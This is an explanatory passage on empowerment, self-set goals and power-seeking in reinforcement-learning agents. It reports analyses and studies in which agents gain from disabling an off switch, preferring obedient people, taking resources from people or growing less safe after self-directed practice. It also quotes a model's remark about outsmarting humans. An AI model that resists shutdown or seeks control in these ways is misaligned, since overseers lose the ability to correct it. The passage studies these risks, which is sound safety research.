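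Jung, Polani and Stone (2012), in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, explain why the formula uses the largest mutual information over all the ways an agent could choose its actions. An agent might have 100 actions, 99 of which have the same effect. If it picks each action equally often, it almost always produces that effect, and the mutual information is only about 0.08 bits. If it picks the other action half the time, the mutual information rises to 1 bit, which is right for an agent with two real choices.

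When the outcome of every action is certain, the second term is zero and empowerment is log₂ of the number of states the agent can reach. Suppose an agent on a grid can stay where it is or move one cell up, down, left or right. From an open cell, it can reach five cells in one step, so its empowerment is log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits. From a corner it can reach three (1.58 bits), and from a sealed cell only one (0 bits). In two steps in open space, it can reach 13 cells (3.70 bits).

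If the agent is in a room of nine cells, with a locked door to another room of the same size, and looks far enough ahead to cross both rooms, its empowerment without the key is log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits. With the key it can also reach the doorway and the nine cells beyond, which makes 19 cells and 4.25 bits. Removing an obstacle also increases empowerment. In the open, the agent's one-step empowerment is 2.32 bits. It falls to 2 bits if a person or a box too heavy to push occupies a cell next to the agent, and getting the obstacle removed restores the difference.

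An off switch also lowers the agent's empowerment. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that someone will switch the agent off during its two steps in the open, whatever it does, and that it senses nothing when off. Its empowerment is then 90 per cent of 3.70 bits, or 3.33 bits, so disabling the switch would raise it by 0.37 bits.

### Control as a final goal

Bostrom's convergence thesis explains why an agent with some other goal might seek resources and control. When an agent is rewarded for empowerment, its designer has made control the final goal, and the agent may never use what it gains. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in an introduction also called *Empowerment*, ask whether it is better to own a corkscrew. Most people would say yes, even if they had no bottle to open. Empowerment captures that preference, but it measures only what an agent could do, so an agent that maximises it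 has a reason to keep the corkscrew but no particular reason to use it.

Salge and colleagues treat zero empowerment as equivalent to death, and they note that maximising empowerment gives an agent a natural drive to preserve itself. They also contrast empowerment with curiosity. An agent driven by empowerment that has plenty of control but knows little about its surroundings has no reason to explore, unless exploring might reveal a place where it would have more control.

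Whether maximizing empowerment is an open-ended goal depends on what the agent can change about itself. With k possible actions and n steps, empowerment can't exceed n × log₂ k bits, so an agent with five actions that looks five steps ahead can never have more than 11.6 bits in any environment. But Klyubin and colleagues point out that an agent can also raise its empowerment by changing its sensors and its actuators (the parts it acts with). An agent able to buy more robot arms could keep raising this limit. Each addition would always gain it something, but less and less, because every further bit requires twice as many reachable states.

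### How well the number matches power

Empowerment covers only effects that the agent can sense. In one of Klyubin and colleagues' examples, a neurosurgeon notices that a patient can make a particular neuron fire. If the patient never perceives the result, that ability adds nothing to the patient's empowerment. Salge and colleagues describe a similar effect in a room containing a box that the agent can push. The agent's empowerment is highest beside the box if it can sense the box, but otherwise is the same as it would be without the box.

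A short horizon leaves out many of the things people mean by power. An agent that looks one step ahead scores as well in a small locked room as in an open field, provided no wall is right next to it. An agent that looks a few seconds ahead gains nothing from money that takes a day to spend. Looking further ahead soon requires too much computation to be practical, because five actions give 3,125 sequences of five steps, about 9.8 million of ten and about 95 trillion of twenty.

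A very long horizon causes the opposite problem. In a maze of 100 connected cells, an agent with a 100-step horizon can reach every cell from any starting point, so its empowerment is log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits, wherever it stands. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", because an all-powerful agent has no reason to prefer one place to another. An agent that already controlled everything it could sense would likewise have no use for more resources, except to defend what it had.

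Some forms of control are also trivial. Belikov warns that an agent might become obsessed with a switch that has a great many settings. For example, a dial that the agent can turn to any of 1,000 positions within five steps gives 9.97 bits of empowerment, while walking five steps in the open gives 5.93. The agent would stay at the dial, even though this control would not make it powerful in the ordinary sense. The problem is worse with continuous quantities, because an agent that could set and sense a position with perfect precision would have infinite empowerment. Even with imperfect precision, an agent could keep raising its empowerment by making larger and larger movements. Designers have to add noise and limit the range of movement to keep empowerment finite.

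People can lower an agent's empowerment by acting on their own plans, which makes the results of its actions harder to predict, or raise it by responding predictably, which lets the agent control them too. Belikov describes an agent that sends messages to another and gets a reliable reply to each, which makes the exchange rewarding even if the messages mean nothing. With 1,000 possible messages, the exchange is as rewarding as the dial. An agent rewarded for empowerment therefore has a reason to prefer obedient people to independent ones, which is close to what people usually mean by a desire for power.

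Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, studied what happens when several agents seek empowerment at once. Each agent treated the others' actions as noise that interfered with its own control. When a tendon joined two agents of unequal strength, one came to dominate the other, but agents of similar strength cooperated. A simulated flock of 125 agents split into two bands heading in opposite directions. These are simple mechanical systems in which no agent could bargain or deceive, but they suggest that the balance of strength matters as much as the reward. An AI system much more capable than the people around it would correspond to the stronger agent in an unequal pair.

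### From key and lava to skills

For years, researchers could compute empowerment only in tiny worlds, because the standard algorithm has to go through every state. Mohamed and Rezende (2015), in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, trained a neural network to predict an agent's sequence of actions from images taken before and after it. More accurate predictions mean that the outcome contains more information about the actions, so they can be used to calculate a lower bound on empowerment. In worlds with up to 400 states, the estimates closely matched the exact values.

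The next experiments used worlds that change, with a horizon of five steps and no task reward. In one, a key opened a door between two rooms. Empowerment was highest around the key until the agent picked it up, and then highest near the door. In another, lava flowed through a maze and the agent built a wall to keep it out. In a third, the agent learned to escape a predator that was chasing it. These worlds are small, but the results confirm what the grid arithmetic predicts.

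A related approach rewards an agent for learning many skills that an observer can tell apart. Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, gave the agent a randomly chosen skill number, z, at the start of each episode. A second network, the discriminator, looked at each state the agent visited and tried to guess the number. The agent's reward was

r = log q(z | s) − log p(z),

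where q is the probability the discriminator gave to the right skill and p is the probability of picking that skill at random. With six equally likely skills, a confident correct guess is worth log₂ 6, or 2.58 bits, and an uninformed one is worth nothing. The method also encouraged the agent to act as randomly as it could while remaining recognisable, which pushed the skills further apart.

A simulated two-legged "half cheetah" learned to run forwards and backwards at various speeds, do flips and fall over. In some standard tests, such as driving a car up a steep hill, at least one skill solved the task although the agent had never received the task's reward. The agent is rewarded as much for falling over as for running, since the discriminator can recognise both. It has no reason to gather resources unless they help it make its skills distinct. In one experiment it started in a narrow hallway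 and learned to walk out into a large room, where its skills had space to diverge.

Eysenbach and colleagues note that their reward can count as a kind of empowerment, with skills in place of actions. But an agent can learn many skills without trying to reach the places where it could use most of them. In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026) use separate policies for learning skills and for reaching those places. The first policy learns distinguishable skills from many starting points, and the range of skills available from a state gives an estimate of that state's empowerment. The second policy gets that estimate as its reward and moves to states where the estimate is high. During training, the second policy acts first, and then the agent carries out one of the skills, which Ji and colleagues describe as accruing power and then spending it.

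What the agent sought depended on what the researchers counted as an outcome:

| Simulated world | What the skills had to control | What the empowerment-seeking policy did |
|---|---|---|
| Four-legged "ant" in an arena with a ball | All 42 measurements, including joints and positions | Went to the centre and stayed there |
| The same arena | The position of the ball | Went to the ball |
| Robot gripper with three cubes | The positions of the cubes | Moved in behind the cubes |
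| Crafter, a survival game like Minecraft | The items the agent carries | Gathered materials and made tools |

Results from the game Crafter are the strongest evidence so far that a reward for control leads an agent to gather resources. An agent with this reward achieved seven or eight of the game's 22 milestones in each run, while the best earlier agent with an intrinsic reward had averaged about 5.5 after the same amount of training. It collected wood and saplings, built a crafting table, used it to make tools, and dodged or killed zombies. Early in training, one agent walled itself in with plants and crafting tables. An agent rewarded only for staying alive learned to survive but not to do the more complex crafting.

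The researchers, however, defined control as control over the inventory. An agent rewarded for being able to change what it carries will naturally collect things to carry. They left out health, hunger and thirst because including them would have given the agent a reason to learn skills such as lowering its own health. The result therefore supports only the narrower conclusion that a reward for control leads to gathering resources when the reward counts control over those resources, or when they help the agent control the things the reward does count.

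An OaK agent would already have some of what Ji and colleagues' method needs, since it learns many options and models of their results. But in the reward-respecting design, its planner counts only the main reward, so the agent would go to states where its options help it earn that reward. A designer who also rewarded the agent for reaching states from which many options work would add a goal of having control.

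### Rewarding an agent for a person's control

An agent rewarded for its own empowerment may seek power over people, so a designer could instead reward it for people's empowerment. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig trace this idea to Christoph Salge and Daniel Polani in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026). In 2017 Salge and Polani proposed replacing Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics with three rules of thumb based on empowerment, one of which is to keep the human's empowerment high. In 2020 Yuqing Du and colleagues added human empowerment to an assistant's other rewards, estimating it from the variety of final states the person could reach.

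This approach is attractive because an assistant can help without knowing what someone wants. For example, it can clear a blocked path before it knows where the person is going. Some evidence also suggests that people care about this kind of control. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, cite studies in which people doing a control task associated low empowerment with frustration and performed better when their empowerment was high.

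In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) trained an assistant to maximise the influence of a person's actions on what happens later. Their measure of influence depends on what the person actually does, so it favours states the person is trying to reach over states that are merely possible. The assistant helped in Overcooked, a multiplayer cooking game, and in mazes with obstacles.

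*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies empowerment to a language model that helps people write code. The assistant learns to write the longest continuation that is predictable enough, as measured by another language model, and then stops. It fills in the routine parts and leaves the next real design decision to the programmer. This version of empowerment is modest and easy to inspect because the designer sets a single threshold for how predictable the text must be.

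A broader version must specify whose empowerment counts. Giving one person the only key to a shared workshop increases that person's options but reduces everyone else's. According to Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that an assistant maximising one person's empowerment measurably reduced a bystander's in 27 to 56 per cent of randomly generated environments.

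The choice of horizon also matters for people helped by an assistant whose only goal is to keep their options open. If the assistant looks one day ahead, it would help them borrow as much as possible, since cash gives them options and the repayments fall outside its horizon. If it looks thirty years ahead, it might discourage them from buying a house or having children, because commitments close off alternatives. People often want to give up options, but the assistant would treat every such decision as a loss.

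People also don't want every option they could have. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues observe that we care whether a room is clean, not where each particle of dust lies. They prove that an assistant maximising human empowerment can leave a person unable to reach any of their goals. In their example, the person has four possible goals and three steps in which to act. The assistant can either make those goals reachable or enable a board of seven unrelated switches. With the board, the person can flip one switch or none at each step, which gives 8³ = 512 possible histories and 9 bits of empowerment. With the goals reachable, the person can attain any one of them at any of the three steps, or none, which gives 13 histories and 3.70 bits. The assistant therefore enables the switches.

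A designer can try to avoid this by counting only outcomes that matter to people, much as Ji and colleagues counted only the inventory. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose a measure based on the goals people might have. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues give it for one person as

power = log₂ [C(g₁)^ζ + C(g₂)^ζ + …],

where C(g) is the probability that the person would achieve goal g if they tried, reduced if success takes longer, and ζ is a number above 1. With ζ at 2, two goals that the person is certain to achieve add up to 2, while four goals with even odds add up to only 1, so the measure favours options that work reliably. In the example with the switches, it prefers the assistant that makes the four goals reachable.

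This assistant doesn't need to know which goal a person has, but it does need a list of possible goals and a model of how people would pursue each one. It would neglect any goal missing from the list. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also warn that a robot maximising this measure could game the choice of goals, and they do not claim that any of the measures they study is a safe objective by itself.

Rewarding an agent for how much control people have also gives it instrumental reasons to seek resources and keep running, because a better-equipped assistant can give people more options. Suppose a robot's help lets someone reach 13 outcomes, and a working off switch adds a fourteenth. The switch raises the person's empowerment from 3.70 bits to 3.81, so the robot has a reason to keep it working. But if the person could reach only five outcomes without the robot, using the switch would reduce their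 empowerment to 2.32 bits. A robot that planned far enough ahead would therefore favor the person having a working switch but never using it.

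## Agents that generate and choose their own goals

Rewards for curiosity and control apply whatever the agent is doing. Some agents instead choose one goal, such as getting a ball into a corner, practise it, and then choose another. Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020), in *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, call such agents autotelic, from the Greek words for "self" and "end". Children inspired the idea, because they spend much of their time on problems that nobody set them.

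### The parts of an autotelic agent

In this framework, a goal consists of a description and a test. If the robot vacuum cleaner practises driving to points in a flat, one goal's description might be (4, 2), meaning four metres along the hall and two metres across it. The test gives 1 when the robot is within 20 centimetres of that point and 0 otherwise. The goal space is the set of all descriptions the agent may use, which here is every point on the floor plan. A generator draws goals from this space, and a selection rule makes some goals more likely than others.

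A single policy takes both the state and the goal as input. The same network drives the robot to the kitchen and to the bathroom, so practice at one often improves the other. An OaK agent instead learns a separate option for each subtask.

Colas and colleagues call an agent autotelic if it selects its own goals, even if engineers defined the set of possible goals and the test for success. More advanced agents also learn how to describe goals and judge success. The agents that Eysenbach and colleagues trained to learn distinguishable skills do both, because the network that predicts the skill number serves as the test for success.

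Unlike OaK, the basic autotelic agent has no main reward, so a robot practising the goal (4, 2) loses no reward by ramming chair legs unless the test for that goal counts collisions. Any restraint has to come from the goals or from limits on what the robot can do.

### One round of practice

The agent draws a new goal at the start of each training episode, as *Autotelic Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Agent Environments* (2022) describes. The vacuum cleaner starts at its dock, observes its surroundings and draws the position (4, 2) as its goal. The policy then drives it for, say, fifty steps. It gets caught on the sofa, ends up at (3, 5) and stores every step in memory.

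Next the agent takes a batch of stored steps and changes the goal attached to some of them. The trip earned no reward for the goal (4, 2), but it did reach (3, 5), so the agent can relabel its steps with that goal and learn from them how to get there. Researchers call this hindsight relabelling, and Colas and colleagues credit it with much of the recent interest in agents that pursue many goals. The agent uses its own test to compute the reward for each step and updates the policy. It may also revise its goal descriptions, its test and its selection rule. Then the world returns to its starting state and the agent draws another goal.

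Hindsight relabelling lets an agent learn to do things it never chose as goals. A robot that knocks open a medicine cabinet while heading somewhere else can learn from the accident how to open the cabinet. A list of the goals it selected would not include that skill.

### Where the goals come from

In most published work, engineers define the goal space. They often use coordinates, such as the position of the robot or of a block on a table, and check whether the agent reached its goal by measuring the distance to the target. A person can read such goals and see the limits of the space.

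Other agents learn their goal space from camera images. A neural network compresses each image into a short list of numbers and can also turn new lists into images, which serve as goals. Colas and colleagues point out that such an agent can generate only goals that lie between things it has already encountered. If it has seen a ball on the left of a table and in the middle, it can aim for positions in between but not for the far right. They regard this as a drastic limit on exploration. It is also a safety limit of a sort, though a weak one, because the goal space expands whenever the agent encounters something new.

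Language removes that limit, because a few words combine into many sentences. IMAGINE, an agent that Colas and other researchers built in 2020, recombines parts of goals it has encountered into new ones. For example, an agent that knows "grasp the red cup" and "grow the blue plant" could set itself the goal "grow the red plant" without having seen anyone do it. Inventing goals this way improved its exploration and its ability to handle unfamiliar goals.

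All of these goals specify a condition that the agent can meet. But Colas and colleagues also use "goal" for a mixture of rewards that an agent chooses to maximise. The game-playing agent Never Give Up, for instance, can choose how much weight to give to curiosity and how much to the game score. Such a goal is open-ended until the episode ends. An agent that sets its own goals may therefore be choosing either targets to reach or things to maximise, and only goals of the second kind are open-ended.

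### Choosing what to practise

An agent that picks goals at random wastes time on those it has mastered and those it cannot yet reach. One remedy is to favour goals of intermediate difficulty, but the agent can then get stuck on goals that depend on luck, much as a surprise-seeking agent gets stuck on coin tosses. For example, a robot that guesses which of two doors the cat will use succeeds half the time however long it practises.

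Learning progress avoids this trap too. If the robot's success rate at opening a drawer has risen from 50 to 70 per cent, while its success at guessing the door has stayed at 50, it practises with the drawer. Many agents also count a fall in success as a reason to practise, so they return to a skill they have begun to lose. One rule from 2021 multiplies the recent change by the share of attempts that still fail:

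priority = (1 − success rate) × change in success rate.

The drawer then gets 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. A task on which success has risen from 10 to 30 per cent gets 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14, so the robot practises it more often. Here learning progress only guides practice and is not a reward that the policy is trained to maximise.

A third group of agents favours goals unlike those they have already reached, which could greatly affect how many resources they collect. Suppose the possible goals include "hold 10 planks", "hold 20 planks" and so on without end, and each goal ends when the agent has that many planks. An agent that seeks novelty always finds a larger number it has never reached, so it keeps collecting. An agent that follows learning progress probably stops early, because once it can reliably collect 30 planks, it has little left to learn from collecting 40. A sequence of modest goals can therefore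 be open-ended even though each goal ends. The designer could prevent this by capping the number of planks.

### Language models that write their own tasks

Language models can generate goals in words, and their training gives them a good deal of information about which goals make sense. *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) describes an early example, an agent that plays Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and make tools but have no set objective. The language model GPT-4 proposes each task. Its prompt includes an instruction to discover as many diverse things as possible and lists what the agent is carrying, what is nearby, and which earlier tasks succeeded or failed.

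GPT-4 then writes a program to carry out the task. A second copy of GPT-4 checks whether the program worked and, if not, suggests improvements. After four failed attempts, the agent moves on to another task. The agent saves working programs in a library so that later programs can call them. In 160 rounds of prompting, it found 63 different items, 3.3 times as many as the agents Wang and colleagues compared it with. GPT-4's weights never changed, so everything the agent learned was in its library and its list of past tasks.

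Newer systems also train the model on the tasks it invents. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, trained one language model both to propose programming puzzles and to solve them, starting from a single program that returns its input. Each puzzle involves a program, an input and an output, and the solver must supply the missing part. For example, if the program doubles a number and the output is 14, the solver must find 7. Python software, rather than the model, runs the program and checks the answer. It also rejects programs that fail, use certain packages that could affect the computer, or give different results when run twice.

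If p is the share of the solver's attempts that succeed, the reward for proposing a puzzle is

1 − p if p is between 0 and 1, and 0 if p is exactly 0 or 1.

If the model attempts a puzzle eight times, the reward for that puzzle is 0.875 if it succeeds once and 0.125 if it succeeds seven times. The formula therefore gives the highest reward to puzzles the model can barely solve, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favouring tasks of moderate difficulty. It also measures how difficult a puzzle is rather than how much the model learns from it. For example, a program that scrambles a number at great length and returns "odd" or "even" might receive a reward of about 0.5 however long the model practised.

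The method still worked well. A model with seven billion weights, already specialised in code, raised its average score on mathematics tests from 23.9 to 39.1 after practising only on its own programming puzzles. Training the proposer contributed little. In a test with a related model, the overall score was 46.8 with that training and 45.4 when the model was simply asked for new puzzles. A steady supply of puzzles with reliable answers seems to have mattered more than the reward for choosing good ones.

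*A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (Jiang, 2026) describes many later variants. Some agents ask themselves questions about unlabelled pictures, some select computer tasks according to their past success, and some build simulated scenes to practise in. Several have no outside check on their answers. They may treat the majority answer among their own attempts as correct, which would reward a model for a mistake it makes consistently.

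Researchers call these agents self-evolving, but the term covers more than self-set goals. Jiang applies it to an agent that supplies at least one of three things for itself: its goals, its feedback or the changes to its own design. An agent can therefore qualify even if it practises only on tasks that people give it. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes evolution without any human intervention as still an aspiration rather than the norm.

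### What would make such an agent gather resources?

An agent that sets its own goals has more reason to gather resources if it can keep them from one goal to the next. In the standard training loop, the world resets before every goal. A robot that picked up a key in the last episode starts the next one without it, so the key is useful only if it helps with the current goal before the episode ends. The model in *Absolute Zero* has even less opportunity to hoard, because only its weights and its collection of past puzzles persist, and a programming puzzle contains nothing to stockpile.

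Voyager resets its world only once, at the start, so it can use wood left over from one task in the next. It can also store things in chests. It made iron tools in all three runs and a diamond tool in one. It gathers resources for fairly ordinary reasons. It is instructed to discover new things, and most new things in Minecraft require materials and tools. Its prompt also includes a warning that it may lack the resources for a hard task, which could lead GPT-4 to propose gathering them first. Wang and colleagues counted how many different items the agent found, not how much of each it kept, so their results don't show whether it collected more than its tasks needed.

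They also tested whether the agent's skills helped it without its possessions. They emptied its inventory, put it in a new world and gave it unfamiliar tasks. With its library of skills, it made a diamond pickaxe in all three attempts, after an average of 19 rounds of prompting. Without the library, it succeeded in two of three attempts and needed 36 rounds. Resetting the world would therefore stop an agent like this from building up a stockpile, but the agent would still know how to build one quickly.

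An agent may not learn to value possessions for later use even if they persist between goals. For example, suppose a robot cuts wood for a series of goals, and sharpening its axe takes three minutes but saves two minutes on each goal. A policy that learns only from how quickly it achieves the present goal will never sharpen the axe, because doing so makes that goal take a minute longer. Over ten goals, sharpening saves seventeen minutes, so a policy that learns from the total time can learn to do it. The standard autotelic policy learns from the reward for one goal at a time, so it would tend to leave the axe blunt even in a world that never resets.

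The selection rule can provide the foresight that the policy lacks. A rule based on recent learning progress does not look ahead, but a language model that plans several tasks in advance can propose "sharpen the axe" as a goal in itself. There is more reason to propose it when the next goals are unknown and the axe would help with many of them. An OaK agent, which also has one continuing life, would get the same foresight from its main value function.

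Agents are therefore most likely to accumulate resources when their possessions last and their learning or planning spans many goals. These features also make an agent useful for long projects, so developers have a strong incentive to add them.

### Measurements of safety

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025) warn in *Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems* that tests of an agent's alignment go out of date if its goals keep changing. Several researchers have begun to test agents before and after a period of learning.

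In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had agents built on seven language models carry out harmless tasks on websites or in simulated households. The agents kept notes on what had worked and consulted them later, while the models' weights stayed the same. When the researchers then gave them harmful tasks, all seven models carried out more of them than they had before gaining this experience, in each of three sets of tests. GPT-4o's success rate on harmful browser tasks rose from 37 to 50 per cent, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet's rose from 17 to 23 per cent.

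The increase seems to come from the content of the notes. In a second experiment, GPT-4o's rate rose from 37 to 51 per cent with notes, but only to 38 per cent with extra instructions of the same length instead. Notes on harmless tasks cover how to get things done, but never when to refuse. Some of the increase reflects greater competence. In the household tests, between 18 and 39 per cent of the newly unsafe cases, depending on the model, arose because the notes corrected formatting errors that had previously stopped the agent from finishing. Adding notes about refusals made the agents safer, but they also refused some harmless requests.

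The tasks in that study came from existing test collections. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested agents that had generated their own practice tasks. One of them, SEAgent, operates a computer and turns its recent failures into new tasks of increasing difficulty. After this training, the share of risky tasks it completed unsafely rose from 39.5 to 55.3 per cent. With phishing websites the share rose from 18.2 to 71.4 per cent, but with CAPTCHAs it fell from 44.4 to 12.5 per cent.

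Shao and colleagues also tested four models from *Absolute Zero*, and all became less safe. The seven-billion-weight coding model refused 31.3 per cent of requests for malicious code before it practised on its own puzzles and 0.6 per cent afterwards. The team found that safety declined even when the self-made training material contained nothing explicitly harmful. One model's share of safe answers fell from 64 to 59.5 per cent, and a short period of safety training raised it only to 62.75 per cent.

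It is hard to attribute these results to self-set goals in particular, because notes from tasks that people had chosen also made agents less safe. Practice at completing tasks may have this effect no matter who chooses them. Comparing the agent with a copy trained for as long on tasks chosen by people would help show whether choosing its own goals makes the agent less safe.

More importantly, these experiments measure whether an agent carries out a harmful request or falls for a trap, not whether it seeks power. Either behavior can occur without the other. For example, an agent could refuse every harmful request while steadily collecting passwords. Shao and colleagues list unnecessary resource consumption among the risks they did not examine.

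Two observations come a little closer. In a simulated customer service job, an agent granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It then began to associate refunds with high ratings, and after fifty stable rounds its behaviour suddenly became much less safe. This resembles the maze agent that learned to overvalue keys, except that the customer service agent was giving resources away. In *Absolute Zero*, a model based on Llama 3.1 wrote while reasoning that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao, Wu and colleagues called this an "uh-oh moment" and acknowledged that they had not addressed how to manage such a system safely. The remark is worth following up, but a few strange sentences from a model that could only write and solve puzzles are weak evidence of what it would do with real opportunities.

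### How to test for the pursuit of resources

Researchers could test this directly by putting an agent in a persistent world with materials, locked doors and keys, and letting it choose its own goals for thousands of rounds without telling it to collect anything. They would record how many keys it held beyond those its current goal required, and how much time or progress it gave up to get them.

Researchers would need several comparisons to interpret the result. A person could give one copy of the agent the same goals in the same order, which would show whether choosing the goals makes a difference. Another copy could lose its possessions after each goal. The world should also contain a useless object as easy to collect as a key, because an agent that gathers both equally may just have a habit of picking things up. A person should set the tasks for the final measurements. Jiang recommends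 evaluating agents on goals they don't control, since an agent that chooses its own test can improve its score by choosing easier goals.

After some time, the researchers could unlock every door for good. An agent that had gathered keys only to open doors should soon stop. If it kept gathering them long after it had the chance to learn that they were useless, the keys would have become something close to a final goal. The researchers could also ask for the keys back while the doors were still locked, and measure how much the agent would give up to keep them.

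## Why having many possible goals can favour resources and control

An agent that keeps setting itself new goals may hold on to a key because it does not yet know which doors it will want to open. Omohundro and Bostrom argued informally that resources and control help with most goals. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) formalised part of this argument in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They proved that in environments with certain symmetries, the best policy for most reward functions keeps more outcomes within reach. How much this result predicts about a real agent depends on what "most" means and when the agent learns its goal.

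### Power as average attainable reward

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. To measure it in a state s, they take many possible reward functions, work out the most reward an agent could collect from s under each one, and average the results:

power(s) = [(1 − γ)/γ] × E[V*(s) − R(s)].

V*(s) is the largest total discounted reward the agent could obtain starting from s, R(s) is the reward for being in s now, and E is the average over the reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent cannot change where it already is. The fraction in front turns the total into an average per step. Empowerment, by contrast, measures how many outcomes an agent can reliably produce, whatever those outcomes are worth.

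If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in one state can expect 1/2 per step. An agent that can choose between two states and stay in the better one expects 2/3, and with n states it expects n/(n + 1). Each extra state adds less than the one before. Going from one to two raises power by about 0.17, while going from 99 to 100 raises it by only 0.0001. A state also adds less if the agent can't stay in it. If the agent can stay in one of two states but has to leave the other after every visit, its power is about 0.59 with a discount of 0.9, compared with 0.67 if it can stay in both.

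### What "most" means

Suppose an agent can either switch itself off for good or go into one of two rooms and stay there. A reward function gives these three final states the rewards 0, 0.5 and 1 in some order. Being off is best in two of the six possible orders, and one of the rooms is best in the other four. With 99 rooms and 100 different rewards, being off is best in only 1% of the possible orders.

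The general proof relies on swapping rewards. If a reward function makes being off the best choice, swapping the reward for being off with the reward for one of the rooms produces a function that makes that room the best choice. Every reward function that favours switching off therefore has a counterpart that favours staying on, so those that favour switching off cannot be the majority. "Most" here means most of the ways of arranging the same rewards among the states. The argument works whenever one set of options contains a copy of another, meaning that relabelling the states would make the first set include every possibility in the second.

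Turner and colleagues proved one version for any discount, but it requires a close match between the two sets of options, which few environments provide. Another version, which is also the one that fits the Alberta Plan, covers agents that maximise average reward over unlimited time. It applies much more widely because it compares only the states or cycles in which the agent could end up.

In the video game Pac-Man, for example, a player caught by a ghost stays in a single "game over" state, while a player who survives can still reach thousands of other states. Most reward functions therefore favour survival, including many unrelated to the game's score.

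The theorem for average reward describes where an agent tends to end up but not how it gets there. A robot may pass through a place where it would never stay, and in some environments seeking power is a detour for most reward functions. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but did not prove, that agents accumulate resources if they care about the distant future nearly as much as the present. They also say that nobody yet understands formally when an agent that seeks power will take it from others. The tendency to seek power can also make an agent careful. Breaking a vase removes options, so most reward functions favour leaving it intact, at least at first.

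### Four levers behind two doors

Another invented example shows why it matters when the agent learns its goal. An agent can go through only one of two doors. There is one lever behind the left door and three behind the right. Its goal is to pull one particular lever, which is equally likely to be any of the four, and success is worth 1 point.

If the agent learns which lever it needs only after choosing a door, it succeeds a quarter of the time on the left and three-quarters of the time on the right. So it will always go right, and it will give up as much as half a point to do so, for instance by paying a toll or getting rid of someone blocking the way.

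If the agent learns its goal before choosing, it always succeeds. It goes right three times in four because the lever it needs is there. In those cases it would give up as much as one point to get through the right-hand door, and in the remaining case it would give up nothing. It values the door only for reaching that lever, not for keeping its options open.

Turner's theorem is about how many agents would go right in an imaginary group, with one agent for each reward function and each agent knowing its own. An observer who doesn't know an agent's goal can predict with 75 per cent confidence that it will choose the right-hand door, though the agent itself is not uncertain. An agent that is uncertain about its own goal has a reason to value options, and every such agent goes right.

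Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, analysed uncertain agents. In their model, an assistant acts for some time before a person tells it which reward function to maximise. They compare it to an Uber driver who has no passenger yet and waits where many likely customers are close by, and to an empty restaurant that prepares for whatever its customers might order. If there is a fixed chance p on each step that the assistant will learn its goal, it should behave until then as if its reward were

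R′(s) = (1 − p) × R̄(s) + p × V̄(s).

R̄(s) is the reward for state s averaged over all the possible goals, and V̄(s) is the average, over the same goals, of the most reward the agent could earn from s once it knew its goal. If R̄(s) is the same for every state, it doesn't affect which policy is best, and the best policy is to maximise power until the agent learns its goal. Seeking power is then the correct response to the situation, not a sign that the agent has learned the wrong goal. Turner and his co-authors warn that maximising power may be a bad idea when people share the environment, since the agent might prevent them from correcting it or move too far away for them to reach it easily.

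A reward for being prepared can also lead an agent to take things from people. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, wanted to discourage agents from breaking things, so they rewarded an agent for remaining able to do possible later tasks. They point out that such an agent has a reason to take food from someone who is eating it, because a later task might involve the food. With a discount factor of 0.9, a task the agent could finish in two steps is worth 0.81 if the agent saves the food and nothing if the person eats it.

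Krakovna and colleagues propose comparing the agent's situation with what would have happened if it had followed a default course of action, such as doing nothing. The agent gets credit for being able to do a later task only to the extent that the task would have been achievable under the default. If a person would have eaten some food, for example, the agent gets no credit for saving it. Krakovna and colleagues proved that this removes the incentive to interfere in environments where nothing happens by chance, though a designer still has to define what counts as doing nothing. An agent can therefore prepare for unknown goals without taking whatever might be useful, but only if someone builds in this comparison.

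### An agent that expects to choose more goals

An agent that draws a new goal whenever it finishes the last one resembles the agent that chooses a door before learning which lever it needs. It does not know what it will want next, so it might value anything that would help with many goals, depending on how it learns. Nobody has proved a theorem about this case, but the lever example suggests how such an agent would behave.

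Suppose the agent has just finished one goal and must permanently choose a door before drawing ten more levers at random, one after another. If its policy learns only from success at the current goal, the choice of door doesn't affect its reward, and even the smallest penalty will make it avoid the right-hand door. An agent leaves its axe blunt for the same reason when each goal counts separately. If the policy learns from its total success, the right-hand door adds five successes on average, so the agent will accept a penalty of up to 5 points to choose it. With an endless series of goals and a discount of 0.99 from each goal to the next, it will accept a penalty of up to 50. The more future goals training takes into account, the more the agent will give up for a lasting advantage.

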